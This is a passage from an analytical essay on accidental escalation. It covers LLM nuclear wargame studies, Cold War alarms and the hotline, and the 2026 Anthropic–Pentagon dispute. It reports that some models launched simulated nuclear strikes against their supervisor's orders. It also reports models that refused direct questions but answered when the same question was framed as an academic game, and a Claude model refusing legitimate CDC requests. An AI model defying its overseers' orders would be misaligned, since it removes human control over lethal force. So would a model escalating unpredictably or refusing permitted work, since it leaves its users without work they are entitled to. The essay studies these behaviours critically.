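Payne's prompts also gave the leaders personalities. They describe Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and ready to take risks, and Alpha's as cautious but worried about looking weak. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style. That is a reasonable defence of the differences between models, but a weaker defence of their judgements of each other, which he says "emerged organically". One example is GPT-5.2's view of Gemini as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. Almost all of those words appear in the intelligence briefing about Beta that Alpha's leader received.

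A model that has read that its opponent is erratic will naturally take a sudden, accidental escalation as confirmation. Jervis described a similar mistake in officials who held strong prior theories, but in this case Payne gave the model its theory.

All three models are now out of date, as Payne expected. Newer ones may behave differently, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's coding experiment. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when their prompts emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. Newer models are therefore still sensitive to the prompt, even if their individual styles have changed.

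### Earlier and later tests

Researchers had worried about escalation by language models for two years before Payne's study. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and three co-authors published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Each day, every model-run nation wrote up to 250 words of reasoning and then chose actions such as trade talks, messages, cyberattacks or nuclear strikes. The nations' choices became public at the same time, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began in peace, and others began after an invasion or a cyberattack by one of the nations.

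Rivera and colleagues found that the models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models produced rare outbursts of violence or nuclear use. It also summarises a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

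Lamparth and colleagues added human players in 2024, in *Human vs. Machine*, a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and could not take account of differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, describe the result more cautiously, saying that the models *could* be more aggressive, in a game that had no nuclear options. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the humans and every model chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. The humans escalated more than some models and less than others.

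Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Their benchmark, from August 2026, is far larger than the games but much simpler. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The benchmark varies the country that the model advises and adds sentences about the danger, which turns the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

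The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

This seems to contradict Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and concluded that the taboo against it was no impediment. Part of the difference comes from how the acts are counted. His 95% is the share of games in which at least one act reached 450, including threats against cities (850 and 950) and acts that an accident pushed to 450 or above. (King's College London's press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies the 95% to nuclear threats.) Payne lists 28 acts at 450 or above that left the opponent another turn. If every final act had also been that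 high, the total would be 70 of about 658 acts, so between 4% and 11% of acts reached that level.

That is still well above the benchmark's figure for nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the situation. Jensen and colleagues' models gave one piece of advice, with no opponent, score or deadline, while Payne's had to win a game. When the benchmark included sentences saying the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often. Payne's deadlines had a far larger effect in the same direction. GPT-5.2 took nuclear actions at 450 or above in 17% of its open-ended games and 100% of its games with a deadline.

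Which country the model advised made a bigger difference than the added sentences. Averaged over all models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if a country's name alone can triple the rate, Payne's detailed portraits of two leaders could easily have shaped his results too.

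*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that language can also affect whether a model recommends a strike. It tested nine models in one fixed crisis in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and launching them always won. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and took part only when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Getting a model to play a wargame may therefore depend on presenting the decision as one with no real stakes, which limits all these experiments.

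The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options leave out private messages and requests for more information, which a government unsure of the other side's intentions would most need. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

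Its most troubling result is the models' inconsistency. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This is also a reason to be careful with Payne's tournament, because rerunning a game might have produced a different winner.

Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A government that relied on such advice could move from a conventional threat to a nuclear one because a model happened to answer differently that day. Its rival would look for a policy change to explain the new threat, even though the policy hadn't changed.

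## Soviet–American nuclear alarms and the Washington–Moscow hotline

Payne's simulated leaders could make a public statement every turn, but none used one to admit an accident. In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had almost the opposite problem. Both were trying to end the crisis by the end of the second week, but their letters took hours to arrive, and their forces kept doing things that neither man had ordered.

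### October 1962: slow letters and stray planes

On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev wrote Kennedy a long letter suggesting that the missiles could leave Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The US embassy in Moscow received it in the late afternoon and had to translate, encode and telegraph it, so nearly twelve hours passed before the State Department had the whole text. The Soviet embassy in Washington also relied on slow methods. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that he sent coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger.

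On Saturday morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had come to think an invasion less likely and decided to ask for more. Kennedy needed a quick way to ask which offer still stood. Faster delivery of Khrushchev's letters would not have prevented the confusion, since the second one arrived almost at once by radio.

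Two incidents with U-2 spy planes made that Saturday more dangerous. One pilot, flying from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect him. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, heard about the flight only as it was leaving Soviet airspace. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

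A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Two Soviet generals on the island had ordered the launch without Moscow's authorisation when they couldn't reach their commander. Both incidents were accidental escalation by the definition used here, because neither government intended them.

Kennedy understood that the American pilot had strayed off course by accident. According to the State Department official Roger Hilsman, he said that "there is always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word". But he and his advisers mistook the shoot-down for a decision by Moscow. GPT-5.2 made the same error when it attributed Claude's accidents to a bias towards escalation. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but he held off.

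That evening Kennedy accepted the terms of the first letter, and his brother Robert privately told Dobrynin that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow on Sunday because the diplomatic route was too slow.

### November 1983: an exercise that resembled an attack

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, so headquarters exchanged messages and few troops moved. The 1983 exercise came during a tense autumn. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles of Duke University quotes the KGB's head of foreign intelligence telling an ally that everything had indicated the airliner was a spy plane.

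The exercise came at the end of a larger series, during which 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists other features that an observer could have misread. The exercise simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet officers also knew that an exercise could hide preparations for an attack, because Moscow had used one as cover when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

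Jones and his co-authors work at the National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that spent 12 years getting the main American report on the episode released. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House, completed the report in 1990 after more than 75 interviews. The board found that the Soviet military had responded to the exercise on an unparalleled scale. Soviet aircraft made over 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and all other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat.

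The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It concluded more cautiously that the United States might have unintentionally put relations between the two countries on a "hair trigger". It also criticised American analysts for assuming that, because they knew the United States would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too. Jervis had identified the same assumption as a cause of spirals.

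Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity at the time but advised against raising the American alert level. The board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes a memo in which Perroots wrote that he later learned all units of the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known this.

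Perroots's restraint had the same effect as generosity in the repeated game, but he held back because he saw too little evidence to act on. If he had known more about the Soviet aircraft but not why they were on alert, he might have shown less restraint.

Miles thinks the war scare is largely a myth. He traces most of it to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that made him think the KGB feared a countdown to nuclear war. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive. Gordievsky also wrote that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it, so a rumour sent to Moscow could come back looking like intelligence.

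The board believed that a KGB project called RYaN had heightened Soviet fears. RYaN was meant to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from signs such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the evacuation of museums. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers settled on their final list of 292 indicators only in 1986, and the head of East German foreign intelligence considered it a waste of time.

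The Soviet bloc also understood the exercise fairly well. An East German military report described the scenario in advance and noted that the scenario did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Soviet officers monitored the network that NATO would use to order a nuclear launch, and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. At the second, it decided not to shoot down the next foreign plane that strayed into Soviet airspace.

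This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a first strike, but weaker evidence about the officers in East Germany and Poland whose aircraft went on alert. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) cites a 1984 estimate in which American intelligence analysts reasoned that Moscow could not have expected an attack, because it had alerted only selected air units. But air commanders may have been more worried than Moscow was, and officers can act without permission, as two generals did when they fired on an American plane over Cuba.

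Some of the sceptics' other evidence is also weaker than it looks. Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. But the same article dates the nuclear part from 7 November, and by the board's account Soviet aircraft stayed grounded until the 10th. Miles also relies on officials who did not remember the exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, could not recall Able Archer but considered Autumn Forge and Reforger, the larger exercises around it, NATO's most dangerous manoeuvres, so some witnesses may have known the events under another name.

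The Soviet display of fear was hard to interpret because Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Western Europe, and looking frightened helped the campaign. A Kremlin adviser later said, "we scared our own people." In Miles's 2021 article, Reagan's national security adviser recalls that the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending. Jones and colleagues report that after reading a CIA summary in June 1984, Reagan called the events "really scary". Arming aircraft is better evidence of fear than speeches about the danger of war, because it takes more effort and risks an accident. But a government might also arm aircraft to show that it is ready.

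Most likely, the Kremlin did not expect an attack, but some of its forces prepared for one in a way that an American alert could have made more dangerous. The records that could settle the question are mostly in closed Russian archives. American records have also become harder to find. According to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), the State Department deleted records about the exercise from its official history, and the Archive republished them.

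### January 1995: a notice that did not reach the radar crews

NATO did not tell Moscow what each part of Able Archer meant, but Norway did give notice of its research rocket. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three launches planned from Andøya, in northern Norway. One was of a four-stage Black Brant XII, much bigger than anything Norway had launched there in more than 600 earlier flights.

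A rocket took off on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights and climbed to 1,453 kilometres. According to the US military's European Command (EUCOM), Russia put its nuclear forces on alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Within minutes, radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the suitcase for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command, so his account may exaggerate the drama.

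The Nuclear Museum in the United States blames a bureaucratic error that kept the notice from senior Russian officials and the radar crews. It is also possible that an office in Moscow filed the letter without anyone noticing the rocket's size. The crews might then have expected another small one.

The letter could have been better. It gave the areas where each stage would fall but not the maximum altitude or how the flight might look on radar. The launch could happen on any morning in a 27-day period. The letter also told the embassies, "No reply to this note is necessary." If Norway had asked for confirmation from the radar command, it would have learned that the crews knew nothing about the launch. A second message on the morning of the launch would have spared them having to remember a letter sent before Christmas.

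### How the hotline works

In Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. Schelling was among those who had proposed one before the crisis. Kennedy (1963) said it would help reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

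The hotline began as a pair of teleprinter terminals, with no red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected them, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Text gives leaders time to consult advisers before answering, and it leaves both sides with the same record. In a phone call, a leader might improvise, and an interpreter would have to translate a threat in seconds.

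Each side writes in its own language, and the receiver translates. The sender can choose its words exactly instead of relying on a translator's weaker command of the other language, and the receiver can check the original if a phrase seems odd. Translation takes time, which is a serious drawback when a missile might land within half an hour, so the hotline would have been little help to Yeltsin in 1995.

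The operators send each other test messages every hour, day and night, often passages from literature. They chose harmless texts so nobody would look for a hidden meaning. The tests reveal faults, which mattered because builders and farmers accidentally cut the cable more than once. The tests also make silence easier to interpret, because a government that gets no answer on a link that worked half an hour ago can be fairly sure its message arrived.

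The hotline connects the leaders directly, avoiding the embassies and ministries that delayed Khrushchev's letter, but leaders can still report only what they know. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy could not have warned Khrushchev in time about the U-2 that had strayed off course, because nobody had told Kennedy about it. Khrushchev did not yet know that his own officers had shot down another U-2.

The United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies. FAS's *Hotline* gives the example of a military crisis that directly threatens either country and moves too fast for normal diplomacy. If leaders used the link for trade disputes, a message would no longer show that they considered the matter urgent.

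In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (FAS) shows that they kept the original circuits running until both sides were ready to give them up. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (Aerospace Corporation, 1984), they added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and drawings. The other side can check a map of where a unit is and where it is going.

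### Agreements for accidents, ships and missile launches

The hotline gave leaders a way to explain an incident but did not require them to. Three later agreements covered what the two sides should report and who should report it.

| Agreement | What each side promised | How the messages travel |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | To report at once any unexplained nuclear incident that could create a risk of war, and any unidentified objects that alarm its warning systems; to announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction | The hotline, if urgent |
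| Incidents at sea, 1972 | To keep ships at a safe distance, avoid mock attacks, use agreed signals and announce dangerous manoeuvres three to five days ahead | Signals between ships, radio warnings and naval attachés |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | To keep an office open around the clock for routine notices, including those of missile launches | A dedicated link between the two offices |

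The 1971 agreement also requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely during an unexplained nuclear incident, so sending a notice is not enough. In the hospital example, the company that wiped its servers to stop a stray agent would have broken such a rule even if it had also sent an explanation.

The agreement on incidents at sea left complaints to naval officers, who met every year to review them, so a near-collision could stay a question of seamanship instead of becoming a diplomatic dispute. But the agreement worked only where both navies wanted to avoid contact. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there.

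The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, took over routine messages and kept the hotline free for emergencies. Their staff handle so many notices that an unusual one should stand out. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

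The agreements did not help with the Norwegian rocket because they bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Norway's notice therefore went by ordinary diplomatic post to people who did not deal with missile warnings.

### Whether the hotline has helped

Moscow and Washington first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson that they should both work for a ceasefire, and the two exchanged about 20 messages in six days. Johnson's first reply began "Comrade Kosygin", because the American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin properly. Dobrynin later told an American diplomat that some people at the Moscow end had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

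On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. American aircraft took off from a carrier and headed towards the fighting, where Soviet ships and Egyptian forces could see them. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Johnson could have sent the same message just as easily if it were false, but he had made a specific claim that Soviet observers could check within the hour, and neither leader wanted his country in the war.

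Two days later Kosygin threatened over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, including military ones, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson answered that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, expecting Soviet ships to notice. The ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline can carry threats, as critics say, but a government that wants to make a threat will find another route. In October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev's warning that Soviet troops might go to the Middle East alone reached Washington through Dobrynin. A threat sent by hotline at least arrives quickly and in words the leader approved.

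A better objection is that leaders can use the hotline to deceive each other. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for them, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. The hourly tests and secure equipment ensured that Brezhnev's message was authentic, but they couldn't show whether it was true. A leader planning a surprise attack could also use the link to reassure the victim.

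Both governments still seem to value direct links. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reported in February 2026 that the two militaries had kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, even after suspending regular talks. That June, Russia's deputy foreign minister said the hotlines between Moscow and Washington were still working, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026).

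The absence of a nuclear war since 1963 is only weak evidence that the hotline reduces the risk of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious crisis has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. The chance of getting through ten such crises without nuclear war is about 82% without the hotline and 90% with it. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the hotline halves the risk should raise that to only about 52.5% after ten peaceful endings, because that outcome is likely either way.

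Johnson's note about the aircraft reached Moscow while they were in the air, explained something that Soviet observers might have misread, and prompted Kosygin to inform Egypt. No one can know whether anyone would have fired on the planes otherwise. Still, that exchange is better evidence for the hotline than six decades without a nuclear war, because it shows the link working as Kennedy had wanted.

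## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In January 2026, a question from Anthropic about a military raid reached the Pentagon through another company, and defence officials took it as a sign that Anthropic might not support the next operation. Less than two months later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude models.

The two sides were in dispute before the raid. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction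 and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December to 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

### A question about a raid

In early January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, through software from the defence contractor Palantir. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in between the companies. According to a senior defence official, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon.

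Accounts of what Anthropic asked differ. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), an administration official says the company asked *whether* the military had used Claude, and that this suggested the company "might not approve". The Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarised in Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, said an Anthropic employee asked *how* Palantir had deployed Claude. Anthropic said it had discussed nothing with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Either question could have come from an engineer checking how the product had performed or from someone troubled by the raid.

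Palantir had reason to report even a weak suspicion. It does a great deal of business with the US government and, on principle, does not try to control how the government uses its technology. A false alarm would mostly hurt Anthropic, but Palantir could lose the government's trust if it stayed quiet about a real problem.

The Pentagon should therefore have discounted the report somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 such questions express disapproval and the rest are routine. If an executive reports all 10, plus 30 routine ones because they might be trouble, 25% of those reports are right. If the executive reports only 3 routine ones along with the 10, the figure rises to 77%. An official who hears the executive's impression without the original words can't easily tell which case applies.

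*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael reacted to the news by wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next raid. He raised this with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and the leadership realised how much it depended on one supplier. At the time, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Michael gave this account in March, after the relationship had collapsed, so hindsight may have shaped it. But if it is accurate, the question mattered mostly because it drew attention to an existing dependence, which an innocent explanation would not have removed.

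Michael later wrote in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use the technology in an operation. Lin found that the government's evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accept that before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that he had no objection to the use.

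### A hypothetical missile attack

The two sides also disagree about a conversation from before the raid. In Albergotti (2026), *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration's view say that in early December Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help stop, and asked whether Anthropic would refuse because it prohibits autonomous weapons. They say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

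The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places the meeting in January and reports that a defence official paraphrased his answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

Michael's declaration probably refers to the same conversation. He wrote that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. In his memo justifying the government's later action, he had called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin read the same remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

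Both readings could come from a single honest exchange. If Amodei said that Anthropic would consider exceptions in unforeseen cases, he may have thought he was loosening the rules, while an official with minutes to stop a missile would hear that he had to call Anthropic first. In that case, the concession was a reversed signal, because the Pentagon took it as a claim to more control. The drafts that permitted missile defence would settle Michael's example, but not emergencies that nobody had thought to list.

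### From threats to a ban

The dispute then escalated in public while the two men kept negotiating by email.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| 12 January | In a speech, he rejects AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" |
| 13 February | An unnamed official says that the Pentagon is re-evaluating its partnership with Anthropic |
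| 16 February | Axios reports that Hegseth may label the company a supply-chain risk |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Claude; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
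| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the meeting on 24 February, about seven weeks after the raid, Hegseth raised the Palantir story with Amodei, as Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported. Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed any such concern. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said he would not give a supplier a veto.

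He also warned that if Anthropic refused, he might designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential (Fortune, 2026). They make more sense as two ways of applying pressure, but if they were chosen for that purpose, they are weak evidence of what the Pentagon believed.

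On 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Fortune reported that Michael called him a liar with a "God complex". Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth went further in his post, barring anyone doing business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and calling the decision final.

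In private, a deal still seemed possible. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Public commitments tie leaders' hands, as Fearon described, and those made in this dispute may have prevented both sides from accepting a text that their negotiators found acceptable. Lin thought it plausible instead that officials meant to punish the company in public and then quietly make a deal. Either way, Amodei had to guess whether to believe the department's friendly messages or its formal declaration that his company was a threat.

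### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether her injunction affected the designation under the second law (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case.

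On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary Section 3252 describes.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft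 Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not cover the rest of the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

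### Misunderstanding or conflict of interest

One explanation for the dispute is that officials read an ambiguous question, passed on through Palantir, as a refusal, and public statements then made it hard to back down. Michael's account of the alarm supports this. So does the Pentagon's earlier decision to give Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which followed 18 months of vetting and came while both restrictions were in force. Lin found that the private negotiations had stayed respectful and that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

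The Pentagon also misunderstood the technology. Its only written risk analysis was Michael's four-page memo, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Anthropic's sworn declarations, once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and any replacement model has to pass the Pentagon's tests. The government offered no evidence against this. Lin called the error a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked.

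The other explanation is that the two sides understood each other well and disagreed about who should set the limits on military use. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the raid, and Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If that was true, the two sides were not arguing about a planned use. A defence official told Albergotti that surveillance and autonomous weapons were not the issue and that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon.

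Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract because it did not think current law was enough. It said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still violate Anthropic's limits. According to Fortune, it also objected that the last contract language came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will. The D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), says Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation and does not cite the Palantir question as a cause.

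If a misreading was the main cause of the dispute, correcting it should have calmed things down. But the government went ahead with its ban after Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the raid. In court, it stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but it continued to defend the designation. Public commitments may explain some of this persistence, but Amodei made his correction before Hegseth announced his "final" decision, when backing down would have been easier.

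The disagreement over limits therefore seems to be the main cause. The Palantir question probably made it worse by turning a dispute about contract terms into a fear that the next operation might fail. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also shows that this fear was partly reasonable. Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, but it can train a model that refuses a task. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

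Neither explanation accounts for how severe the government's response was. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the solution was to cancel the contract. Banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic protected a missile operator no better than cancelling would have. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Relations were already poor in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation.

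### What a direct, recorded channel could have settled

Amodei and Michael already had a direct channel, and their emails left a record. The channel worked fairly well for negotiating the contract, which they had nearly agreed on when the government imposed its ban. But the two exchanges that caused the most suspicion happened outside that channel, one in a check-in with Palantir and the other in a meeting that each side remembers differently.

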